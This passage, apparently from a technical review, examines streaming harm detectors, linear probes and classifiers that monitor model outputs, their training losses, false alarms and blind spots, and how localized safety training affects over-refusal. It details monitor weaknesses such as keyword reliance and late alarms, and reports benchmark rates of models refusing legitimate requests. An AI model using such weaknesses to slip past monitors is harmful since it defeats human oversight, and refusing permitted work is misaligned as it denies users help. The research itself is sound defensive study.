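Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether locating harm improves safety training. They used their Streaming Content Monitor, otherwise a detector, to give each token of a rejected response a harm score *s*<sub>t</sub>, and put the scores into DPO as weights:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\gamma \sum_{t \in \text{chosen}} \ell_t \;-\; \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{rejected}} s_t\, \ell_t\Big)$$

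Here γ plays the role of DPO's β. If the monitor scores the greeting and the background close to 0, they contribute almost nothing to the loss, and training mainly penalizes the dangerous instruction. The model should then learn to avoid the instruction when it reaches that point in the response, with less direct pressure to avoid the opening. W-DOOR, by contrast, puts extra weight on the key tokens of refusals.

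The experiment started from an uncensored 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 to 10. After ordinary DPO, harmlessness scores on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF averaged 4.90 across five categories (5.57 for social bias, 4.11 for pornography, 2.60 for emotional harm, 5.70 for physical harm and 6.50 for insults). With token weights, they averaged 5.89 and ranged from 3.90 to 7.60. Helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of general two-turn conversations, was slightly lower with token weights, at 5.42 compared with 5.61.

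An increase of one point is encouraging, but the test seems to have been very small. Three of the five harmlessness scores for each method are exact tenths, which suggests that each score averages about ten whole-number grades. With so few prompts in a category, a few lucky answers can move the score by a point. The difference in helpfulness is also small enough to be noise, since MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

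It is also unclear whether the improvement came from where the weights were placed. In FineHarm, about a third of the words in a typical harmful response are labeled harmful, so weights from a monitor trained on those labels probably remove most of the penalty on rejected responses. GAW-PO's constant-weight test showed that a smaller penalty can help by itself, at least when training is aggressive. Li and colleagues didn't report a similar test. Training with a constant weight equal to the monitor's average score would be an easy way to find out whether placement matters.

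They also didn't measure refusals. A refusal gets a good harmlessness score, so the model might have improved by refusing more often, and MT-Bench would reveal this only if the model refused ordinary requests. One reason to suspect this is that, with less penalty on the rejected response, the loss can reach the same value only if the chosen response becomes more likely, and many chosen responses in safety data are refusals. But training also discourages friendly openings less, which should make refusals rarer. We can't tell from the published scores which effect is larger.

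### Harmful text and the choices that lead to it

Multiple instance learning and credit assignment both fit scores for the parts of a response to one number for the whole response, so both need harmless responses that begin like harmful ones. A developer who can sample from the model has an advantage, because sampling many continuations of the same greeting may produce some harmless ones.

Multiple instance learning usually takes a maximum, so two dangerous instructions can both score 1, while credit assignment usually divides a total, so they have to share it. A developer can convert harm scores into shares by giving each sentence the amount by which it raises the highest score so far. For the scores used earlier to compare pooling rules (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05), the shares are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 0.90. The dangerous instruction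 gets most of the blame, and the greeting gets very little.

That division still differs from credit, because a harm score depends on the text and its context, while credit also depends on the model that wrote the text. Suppose training teaches the model to greet users warmly and then decline dangerous requests. The greeting loses its negative credit because it no longer makes a harmful ending more likely, but the dangerous instruction is as harmful as before. Developers can therefore keep using harm scores after the model changes, as long as their standard of harm stays the same, but they have to estimate credit again.

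## Detectors trained on whole-response labels and their false alarms

Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor learn their token scores from labels on parts of a response. Several other streaming detectors learn theirs from response-level labels alone, and they differ mainly in how they apply a response's label to each token. Their designers all face the same problem with broadcasting the label to every token, which arises when a harmful and a harmless response share an opening.

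### Why broadcasting causes false alarms

A detector trained by broadcasting learns to score a shared opening by how often the responses that begin with it are harmful. If half of those responses are harmful, the opening scores 0.5, even though the opening itself is harmless.

With a perfectly trained detector, a high threshold would prevent most of the resulting false alarms. The detector would score the dangerous instruction at 1, so a developer could set the threshold at 0.95 and ignore openings that score 0.5. But real detectors score some harmful text well below 0.95 and would miss it at that threshold. Broadcasting also makes detectors harder to train. Each token of the opening keeps a loss of about 0.69 however long training continues, so a hundred shared tokens can outweigh the training signal from twenty dangerous ones.

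The score also depends on the share of harmful responses in the training data. In Wei and colleagues' five training sets, 20% to 57% of responses are harmful. Harmful responses are probably far rarer in live traffic, since recent production systems refuse under 0.1% of queries. An opening that leads to harm half the time in training may almost always be harmless in live traffic, but the detector will still score it 0.5.

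### Giving the opening less weight

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training of a linear probe, which reads the activations from every layer of the model at each token. One change is to average its logits (raw scores, which the logistic function turns into probabilities) over the latest 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 8 and the fifteen before it have −2, the average is about −1.4, so that one high score doesn't trigger an alarm. Averaging also delays justified alarms. If harmless tokens score −2 and harmful ones score 3, the average turns positive only at the seventh harmful token.

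Second, they weight the loss at each position by a softmax over the averaged logits:

$$L = \sum_t w_t \, \ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j}}$$

Here *z̄*<sub>t</sub> is the averaged logit at position *t*, and ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the standard loss for comparing that position's score with the response's label. Take three positions with logits of −2, 0 and 3:

| | Logit −2 | Logit 0 | Logit 3 | Weighted total | Plain average |
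|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | | |
| Loss if the response is harmful | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Loss if the response is harmless | 0.13 | 0.69 | 3.05 | 2.92 | 1.29 |

When the response is harmful, the weighting almost removes the penalty for scoring its first position as harmless. When the response is harmless, the penalty for the one high score is more than twice what it would be under a plain average. This larger penalty suits a streaming detector, since one confident mistake is enough to block a whole answer. Because the weight comes from the score itself, training can't offset a high score with a low weight, as it can with attention pooling.

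The same weighting moves the shared opening's score away from 0.5. Suppose the opening has a logit of 0, the dangerous instruction after it in the harmful response has a logit of 3, and the continuation in the harmless response has a logit of −2. The opening's weight is then 0.05 in the harmful response and 0.88 in the harmless one. With those weights held fixed, the best score for the opening is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.88) ≈ 0.05. Even if nine in ten responses with this opening were harmful, its best score would be 0.33, compared with 0.9 under broadcasting.

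The weighting works only once the dangerous text scores higher than the opening. At the start of training all the logits are similar, so the weights are nearly equal and the method behaves like broadcasting. If an opening appears only in harmful responses, nothing in training lowers its score. The weighting therefore makes better use of harmless responses that begin like harmful ones, but the detector still needs them in its training data.

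Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes by training probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and running them on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe with neither change missed the most attacks, each change helped on its own, and the probe with both missed the fewest, about 1.4%. It also did better than two versions of maximum pooling, which score each position by the highest score so far.

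Because every probe had the same refusal rate on WildChat, the improvement can't come simply from flagging more often. A developer could presumably raise the better probe's threshold to get fewer false alarms with the same number of missed attacks, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many fewer.

False alarms are also easy to avoid on WildChat, since most of its users aren't asking about pathogens or reagents. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier models did. So the new training method may help the chemistry student less than the 0.1% suggests. The attack test doesn't measure location either, because an alarm anywhere in a harmful exchange counts as a success.

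### Why production refusals fell

Judging by Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the fall in production refusals from 0.38% with the original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 to 0.05% seems to have come from something other than the new loss.

The original system had one classifier for the prompt and another that read the output as it appeared. Developers trained both on synthetic conversations, generated from a written list of rules about what is allowed. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt this system, then replaced its two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and response together. Next they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so that the expensive one only had to check suspicious exchanges. In the last version, the linear probe does the first check:

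| System | Production queries refused | Cost relative to the rebuilt original | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original | 0.073% | 100% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

The rebuilt original, which contained none of the new ideas, already accounted for more than nine tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. Its underlying models, thresholds and traffic differed from those of the first version, and any of these could explain the drop. Refusals then rose from 0.036% to 0.050% when the probe was added, but this may not mean much because the systems protected different Claude models at different times.

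The probe's clearest benefit is that it adds little computation, since it reuses activations the model has already produced. The lower vulnerability rate is less certain because it is based on too few serious vulnerabilities to show a real difference. There was one in about 198,000 attack queries, compared with five in 569,000 for the two classifiers in sequence.

Checking in two stages probably does more to prevent false alarms than the table suggests. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system refuses only about one in 110 of those exchanges. The final logit for each exchange sent to the classifier is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's, so the classifier can often prevent a refusal when the probe reacts too strongly to chemical vocabulary. A developer who relied on the probe alone would need a much higher threshold.

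### When one alarming word is enough

He and colleagues argue that softmax weighting, which weights the loss toward high scores, lets a few high-scoring tokens determine the verdict, as does maximum pooling. Suppose most harmful exchanges in the data name a pathogen. Once a probe scores the name highly, it fits those exchanges, and the weighting leaves little pressure to learn anything else from them. Harmless exchanges that mention the pathogen push the name's score down, but only until that pressure balances the upward pressure from the harmful exchanges. The score falls further only if the probe learns better evidence of harm from the harmful exchanges. He and colleagues blame the pooling rule as well as the data, because false alarms persisted even though the training data contained plenty of harmless text on the same subjects.

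Their method keeps the 16-token windows but changes the rest. It takes the eight windows with the highest average logits, averages those eight, and compares the result with the label. For harmless exchanges only, it adds a penalty on the spread of the window scores:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \frac{\sum_t p_t (\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t / 2)$$

where μ is the average of the *z̄*<sub>t</sub> with weights *p*<sub>t</sub>. If four windows in a harmless exchange have logits of −3, −3, −3 and 2, the penalty is about 6.1. If all four have −3, it is zero. The penalty counts for a hundredth of its value in the total loss. He and colleagues leave it out for harmful exchanges because a high score in just a few places may be correct there. On the chemistry tests, including it everywhere lowered the results by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

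Neither part works quite as He and colleagues describe. The eight highest windows can all contain the same word, because the windows start one token apart and a single token belongs to 16 of them. An alarm can therefore rest on one region of the text, although they want several to support it. They also say the penalty promotes agreement among neighboring tokens, but its formula doesn't depend on order, so the penalty would be the same wherever the high-scoring window stood.

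The method still performed much better than the softmax-weighted loss. Cunningham is one of its designers, so the comparison probably treats the older method fairly. The table gives results on the biology tests. The measure is the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that stops the higher rates from dominating:

| Training rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
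|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Softmax-weighted loss with the penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Eight highest windows with the penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the windows, mainly on tests where harmless text is hardest to recognize. With Qwen3, the score for separating attacks from WildChat conversations rose from 86.7 to 94.1. On a second set, where the harmful and harmless conversations are both about biology, it rose from about 35 (calculated from the published averages) to 66.9. Scores on the chemistry tests rose by only 1.7 to 2.8 points.

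He and colleagues also report a 35.55% improvement in the share of harmful exchanges caught when 1% of harmless ones set off an alarm. They call this a relative gain, but it is probably a difference in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report in the same way on the logarithmic measure is exactly 82.15 minus 65.35. They ran their sensitivity tests on the test data, and the settings that did best were the ones they used throughout, so all of these gains may be slightly too high.

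The improvement may come from relying less on keywords, but this is less certain. A set of 448 harmless prompts tests this directly by putting dangerous-sounding biological terms into crossword clues, spelling corrections and similar tasks. On these prompts, the new method's ordinary AUC was higher than the softmax-weighted probe's by 1.5 points with Llama and 2.7 points with Qwen3. The differences on the main biology tests were smaller, at 0.8 and 0.7 points, which fits the keyword explanation. Every detector did worse on the harmless prompts, including a fine-tuned language model, so the tendency to rely on keywords isn't limited to probes.

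Pooling near the maximum is probably only part of the problem. An older softmax probe also gives most of the weight to a few tokens, yet with Gemma 2 it scored 73.1 on the biology conversations, almost the same as the new method's 74.0.

The most relevant test for the chemistry student compares harmful requests with 895 harmless chemistry questions from WildChat. The new method scored 68.0, 69.9 and 76.8 with the three models, up from 63.9, 61.7 and 72.4. With Llama, it scored 99.9 when the harmless examples were science exam questions. Real users' questions are evidently much harder to distinguish from harmful requests than exam questions are, so a detector tested only on exam questions may seem much more accurate than it is.

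He et al. found that false alarms remain common in long professional conversations full of technical terms. These conversations score high in many windows, so a rule that ignores isolated spikes can't help. Most probes also flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. These requests use alarming language throughout and are harmless only because they are about a game.

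### Letting the detector revise its targets

Another remedy is to change the target at each token, so that the harmless opening of a harmful response no longer has a target of 1. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains its detector as if the first ten tokens of every response were harmless and the last ten had the response's label. For the tokens between, two penalties discourage abrupt changes and decreases in the score.

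This rules out an alarm in the greeting, but it hardly helps locate where the harm begins. If the scores never fall, their changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the penalty on changes is the same whether the scores rise early or late, gradually or in one jump. That may be why Kelp did so well on whole responses in Ant Group's comparison and relatively badly on individual tokens. Ten tokens also won't cover a long harmless introduction.

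ADTGuard, from Wei and colleagues, estimates the position separately for each response:

1. In the first pass through the data, every token of a harmful response has a target of 1, as in broadcasting.
2. For each harmful response, the method stores the detector's score at every token and measures each rise from one token to the next.
3. It divides the rises by their total and adds them up along the response. This gives a profile *c*<sub>t</sub> that climbs from near 0 to 1.
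4. In the next pass, the target at token *t* is β + (1 − β)*c*<sub>t</sub>. Over the five passes, β is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.

Tokens in harmless responses always have a target of 0. A simple calculation shows what the procedure does to a shared opening. Assume that the detector fits its targets perfectly in every pass and that, in harmful responses, its score rises from 0 before the opening to 1 by the end. The opening's score then depends on how many of the responses with that opening are harmful:

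| Harmful share of responses with the opening | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The procedure works well for an opening that harmless responses often share. At 90%, the score is still above 0.5 after five passes, so the detector would block the remaining harmless responses. At 100%, the targets never change. The first pass predicts how the response will end, so the largest rise in the curve marks the earlier choice, which may be the greeting. Later passes move the target toward the harmful text only because harmless responses keep the opening's score low.

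In one harmful response that Wei and colleagues followed, the average target over the first quarter fell from 1.00 to 0.57 in the second pass, then to 0.41, 0.14 and 0.06. The schedule accounts for most of the early drop. For example, β alone contributes 0.50 of the 0.57.

### One threshold and one seed

The earlier comparison of broadcast and refined targets used 467 harmless responses and 533 harmful ones. With refined targets, false alarms fell from 137 to 38 and misses rose from 10 to 31. These differences are too large to be due to chance in the choice of test responses. Three other schedules for β gave 39 to 41 false alarms and 30 to 34 misses, so the result doesn't depend on the exact schedule. All the runs used the same random seed, though, so they don't show how much the counts would vary with other seeds.

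Comparing the detectors at a single threshold is a bigger problem, because raising the first detector's threshold might have had a similar effect. The two results could lie on the same detection curve. If so, refinement changed the scale of the scores without separating harmful from harmless text any better. A threshold of 0.5 is also especially unfavorable to broadcasting, because it blocks every opening that leads to harm at least half the time in training.

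The experiment therefore shows that refined targets give a better detector when the threshold is left at 0.5, but not whether they do when it is tuned. To find out, Wei and colleagues could raise the first detector's threshold until it also missed 31 harmful responses and then count its false alarms. If the count stayed well above 38, refinement would have improved the detector itself. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by setting every probe to the same refusal rate before comparing them.

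Many of the 467 harmless responses are probably refusals or cautious advice, because the benchmark's prompts come from a set designed to cover safety risks. A user loses little when a detector blocks a refusal, so the 99 false alarms that refinement avoided may include few answers that users would have missed. A separate count of false alarms on helpful answers would show how many.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

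*Safe responses matter* comes closest to claiming directly that multiple instance learning reduces collateral refusal. Its detector, OutGuard, protects models that accept images as well as text. The paper argues that many guards block too much because they judge only the request, which the model might have answered safely. OutGuard instead applies gated attention to the activations of the response tokens, with a separate classifier for each layer and a majority vote among the classifiers for the best layers. It is trained with one label per response, harmful or not, set by a vote of five language models. The paper uses the term "over-refusal" for the detector's false alarms.

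Most of the rival guards in the comparison read only the input, so OutGuard's advantage could come from reading the answer, from training on labels for answers, or from pooling. Fortunately, the paper includes a test that partly separates these. It retrained LoD, one of the rivals, on OutGuard's data and labels. Each cell gives the share of harmless cases blocked, then the share of harmful ones missed:

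| Guard | Protecting LLaVA | Protecting Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| LoD | 62.5% / 0.3% | 63.9% / 0.0% |
| LoD, retrained on OutGuard's data and labels | 11.2% / 9.5% | 13.0% / 0.3% |
| OutGuard | 7.5% / 5.5% | 6.3% / 1.2% |

New data and labels account for about nine tenths of the difference in false alarms between the original LoD and OutGuard. ProGuard, which reads the output but wasn't retrained, still blocked 65% of the harmless cases with LLaVA and 69% with Qwen, so access to the output isn't enough on its own. OutGuard also improves on the retrained LoD. With LLaVA, it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer harmful cases, so a different threshold can't explain the whole improvement.

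That last improvement could still come from the pooling, the vote among layers or two extra terms in the loss. One term concentrates the attention on a few tokens, and the other makes the representations of high-attention tokens similar to each other and different from the rest. The paper removed these components one at a time but reports only the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. Removing the gate or either extra term alone left no layer that passed the selection test, so the paper assigned the worst possible sum, 2. Removing the attention raised the sum, but the sum doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate changed. Testing OutGuard with mean pooling and everything else unchanged, and reporting both error rates, would isolate the effect of the attention pooling.

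OutGuard also blocks many harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the safe prompts from XSTest, it blocked 58% of cases with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen. The retrained LoD did worse, blocking 71% and 100%, but a guard that blocks more than half of such requests would still be unusable.

The likely reason is the training data. The harmless responses consist of 500 answers to everyday questions about pictures, 578 refusals and 269 responses that give warnings or general information. Few if any are helpful answers to questions that merely sound dangerous. OutGuard could therefore fit the training labels by treating any helpful answer on an alarming subject as harmful. This is another case of the missing-coverage problem, which no pooling rule can solve.

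### Whether the alarms come at the right place

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the position of alarms with human judgments. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method finds each feature's highest activation in each response, then keeps the features, typically 32, for which this value differs most between harmful and harmless responses relative to its spread. It adds up the weighted activations of those features at each token. The method chooses features using labels on whole responses, so no one has to label tokens.

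This is maximum pooling applied to features. Fang et al. chose it because the danger often lies in particular words or short phrases. He et al. see this reliance on a few tokens as a cause of false alarms. A feature that responds to a stock opening could also be selected, since it would be active in harmful responses and inactive in harmless ones.

NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming detector. Its whole advantage came from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the best rival scored 63.7. It was about three points behind on BeaverTails and level on Aegis 2.0. Fang and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, and the F1 scores can't replace them because F1 combines false alarms with misses.

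Fang and colleagues tested where each detector first raised an alarm, measured as a fraction of the response's length. They used 300 responses with easily located unsafe tokens, which people had marked. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model and the Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, tended to raise an alarm before any unsafe text had appeared. NExT-Guard's alarms had roughly the same distribution as the human marks.

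An early stop in a harmful response suggests that the detector is reacting to something a harmless response could also contain, although the stop itself isn't a false alarm. The early stops also show that token labels don't guarantee good timing. The evidence for NExT-Guard's timing is weaker than it looks, because two distributions can match even if a detector is early on half the responses and late on the other half.

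ADTGuard raises its alarm late in one of its published examples. A user asks for euphemistic ways to mock someone's weight, and the detector stops the response at token 105, after four taunts have reached the user, and withholds six more. In the companion example, a 424-token discussion of violence online, the detector's highest score is 0.0036 and the whole answer reaches the user. Wei and colleagues chose both examples to show the detector working, and they had no human annotations of where the harm began.

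## Whether training on located harm makes models refuse fewer harmless requests

A model that refuses the chemistry student usually does so in its first few words, so knowing which sentence of some earlier response was dangerous can help only by changing what the model learns in training. The claim that it does help rests on four premises:

1. Penalizing a whole harmful response makes the model less likely to write the harmless text in it.
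2. This suppression spreads to harmless requests, so the model refuses them.
3. The scores that locate the harm are accurate enough to spare the harmless text.
4. A model trained against only the located part is still safe.

If whole-response penalties don't cause the refusals, confining the penalty to one sentence won't reduce them, however accurately a developer locates that sentence.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

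Most benchmarks consist of harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used five of them:

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People wrote them and experts checked them |
| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4 wrote them around alarming words and people reviewed them |
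| CoCoNot | 379 | GPT-4 expanded handwritten examples; models and people checked them |
| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 1,319 | A language model wrote them around alarming words and several models checked them |
| PHTest | 3,269 | An automatic tool wrote them and GPT-4 checked them |

A model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on these prompts, so researchers also have to measure compliance with harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both across several families of benchmarks, and XSTest includes 200 harmful prompts for contrast.

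The easiest way to score the answers is to search for phrases like "I'm sorry", but this misses unhelpful answers that don't use them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) instead used a language model as a judge and told it to count partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures. Its judgments agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.81).

Newer tests grade responses more finely and use more realistic tasks. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biological research prompts, counts partial answers separately. The models in its May 2026 panel refused 30.2% of the time and gave a partial answer another 15.8% of the time. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of those but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals didn't correspond very well to the risk.

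*BioTIER* (2026) has one set of biology prompts that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. It also reports a second test of four frontier models in July 2026, with the same prompts and grading as in May, because companies can change a model's behavior after release. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which must decide whether to take an action or hold back. The agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

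Over-refusal was therefore still common in 2026, at least on tests designed to provoke it. These rates don't predict how often models refuse ordinary users. Tests of commercial systems may also count as refusals some answers that the model would have given but a separate detector blocked.

### What a whole-response penalty does to other text

DPO weights all the tokens of a rejected response equally, so it could plausibly make harmless text less likely too. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found such an effect. After DPO on safety pairs, the model was less likely than the original to write a safe reply once a harmful answer had begun, even though those safe replies were the chosen responses that training was supposed to encourage. This can happen because DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the likelihoods of the chosen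 and rejected responses, and that gap can widen while both become less likely.

This supports the premise that a penalty affects text it wasn't aimed at. But here refusals lost probability, which would make them rarer rather than more common. DPO also reduced general ability in both models. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 53.6% to 47.8% with DPO and to 51.3% with training on safe replies alone. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 57.7% to 56.4% with either kind of training.

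### W-DOOR and its unweighted version

W-DOOR, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, is the best-known use of token weights in safety training. Let *y*<sup>s</sup> be a safe reply to the harmful prompt *x*, and *y*<sup>h</sup> a harmful one. The loss has two terms:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^s_t \mid x,\, y^h_{<k},\, y^s_{<t}\big) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\, s(y^h)\big)$$

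The sum trains the model to switch to the safe reply even after the first few tokens of a harmful one. The other term lowers the probability of the harmful response. In it, *s*(*y*<sup>h</sup>) is the change in that response's log-probability since training began, as in the DPO loss. The weight *w*<sub>t</sub> is the ratio of a DPO-trained model's probability for the token to the reference model's, raised to the power 1/5. If DPO has made "cannot" 32 times as likely, its weight is 2.

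These weights apply only to the safe reply, and the penalty on the harmful response still covers all of it. W-DOOR therefore finds the important words in refusals and doesn't locate harm at all. It is still informative, because Zhao and colleagues also trained the same method without weights, called DOOR. The table gives the success rates of four kinds of attack, followed by the refusal rate on XSTest:

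| | Llama 3 8B, DOOR | Llama 3 8B, W-DOOR | Gemma 2 2B, DOOR | Gemma 2 2B, W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 5.5% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Attacker escalates over several turns | 48.9% | 44.7% | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 9.3% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Optimized fluent prompt (AutoDAN) | 9.5% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| XSTest refusals | 40.7% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

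The weights made the models somewhat harder to attack, and the gain was largest in multi-turn conversations. Zhao and colleagues present the XSTest figures as refusals of harmless queries, and on that reading the weights increased over-refusal by 3.3 percentage points.

That reading is probably wrong. The ten different XSTest rates they report all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 450, the size of the full benchmark. Several of them, including 40.7%, can't come from the 250 harmless prompts alone. The rates therefore seem to include the 200 harmful prompts, which a perfect model would refuse, giving it a rate of 44.4%. W-DOOR's 44.0% could mean almost perfect behavior, or it could mean refusing some harmless prompts and answering some harmful ones. Two different models also have exactly the same pair of rates, which may be a copying error.

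In the same data, penalizing whole harmful responses had little net effect on refusals. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on the safe replies alone. Adding the penalty, which gives DOOR, raised the number of XSTest refusals from 178 to 183 with Llama and from 180 to 183 with Gemma. Opposite changes on harmful and harmless prompts could partly cancel in these totals.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra refusals come from cutting off the harmful response at a random point before the safe reply. An early cut may leave only a greeting or a line of background, so the model learns to switch to a refusal after harmless text. They leave better ways of choosing the cut to future work. A developer with labels showing where the harm begins could place every cut after that point, which would be a more promising use of localization than weighting the penalty.

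### Training on only part of the safe reply

Kim and Kim varied which part of a safe reply a model learns from, and measured refusals each time. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts with safe replies. Each reply had a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what was wrong with the request. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with harmless and harmful prompts:

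| Safe replies in training | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Rationale, then stock refusal | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Refusal in 15 varied wordings, then rationale | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
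| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing one sentence from each safe reply in the training data raised compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful prompts rose slightly on one test, but on four sets of jailbreak prompts it was about the same for the two models (20% and 21%). Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with a rise from 49% to 75% on XSTest.

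The most revealing result is for "Thank you for asking!", which did almost as much damage as an apology even though it doesn't refuse anything. This is presumably because the phrase always came before an explanation of why a request was wrong. A model that has learned this link is very likely to reject the request once it has written the phrase. Stock openings can mislead a harm scorer in a similar way.

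In another test, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 replies whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. The effect sometimes spread beyond the chosen word. Compliance with harmless prompts about money fell from 60% to 42% or lower in all five models, including the four trained to refuse over other words.

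So which text a model is trained on can greatly affect over-refusal. But none of the 256 examples contains a harmful response, so the text worth leaving out was a refusal, which a developer could find without a harm localizer by looking for apologies.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, compared coarse and fine rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning before giving a safe answer. They hoped this would help it recognize which requests are really harmful. On harmful prompts, one reward rose with the harmfulness of the reasoning, up to 0.3, and another rose with the safety of the answer.

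When every token received the sum of the reasoning and answer rewards, the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Giving reasoning tokens only the reasoning reward and answer tokens only the answer reward avoided this decline. Answers to harmful prompts were equally safe under both methods. The finished model, SEAR, had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among comparable open models of its size.

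This is good evidence that a whole-response reward can damage harmless behavior. But the damage occurred because the two rewards favored opposite behaviors, and most safety training doesn't reward harmful reasoning. The comparison of reward schemes also measured helpfulness, which can fall without a rise in refusals. It didn't need a localizer, because a marker already separates the reasoning from the answer.

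### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering pretraining data by document and by token, before any safety training. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the neighboring subject of biology. The document filter dropped whole documents. The token filter ignored single tokens in the loss, and in one version also replaced them with a placeholder.

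Filtering tokens preserved more biology knowledge than filtering whole documents for the same loss of medical knowledge. In models with 521 million parameters, this held as the share of filtered tokens varied from 3% to 50%. Token filtering also removed more of the targeted medical knowledge, because short medical passages often occur in documents that a document filter keeps. At 1.8 billion parameters, training on unfiltered data took about 1/7,000 of the usual compute to match the medical ability of a token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match that of a document-filtered model.

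Rathi and Radford measured refusals as well as lost knowledge. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model whose training data had medical tokens replaced refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary questions no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

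This is the strongest evidence that finer granularity can prevent wrong refusals, since the refusal training was the same for every model and Rathi and Radford repeated it with three random seeds. Their explanation differs from the four-premise argument, though, and involves no penalty for harmful responses. A model that has never learned from medical tokens can tell them apart from familiar ones, which gives it an easy cue for when to refuse.

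The same explanation implies that the method wouldn't help the chemistry student much. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' activations separated two areas of medicine, neurology and infectious disease, less well than those of unfiltered models. The student needs a model that can distinguish harmless from dangerous chemistry, which is also a distinction within one subject.

### Refusals learned from prompts

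Many developers train models on harmful prompts paired with refusals. These pairs contain no harmful responses, so there are no harmful parts of a response to locate. If this training alone can make models refuse harmless requests, the cause must be the prompts, the refusals or which prompts the model already represents as similar.

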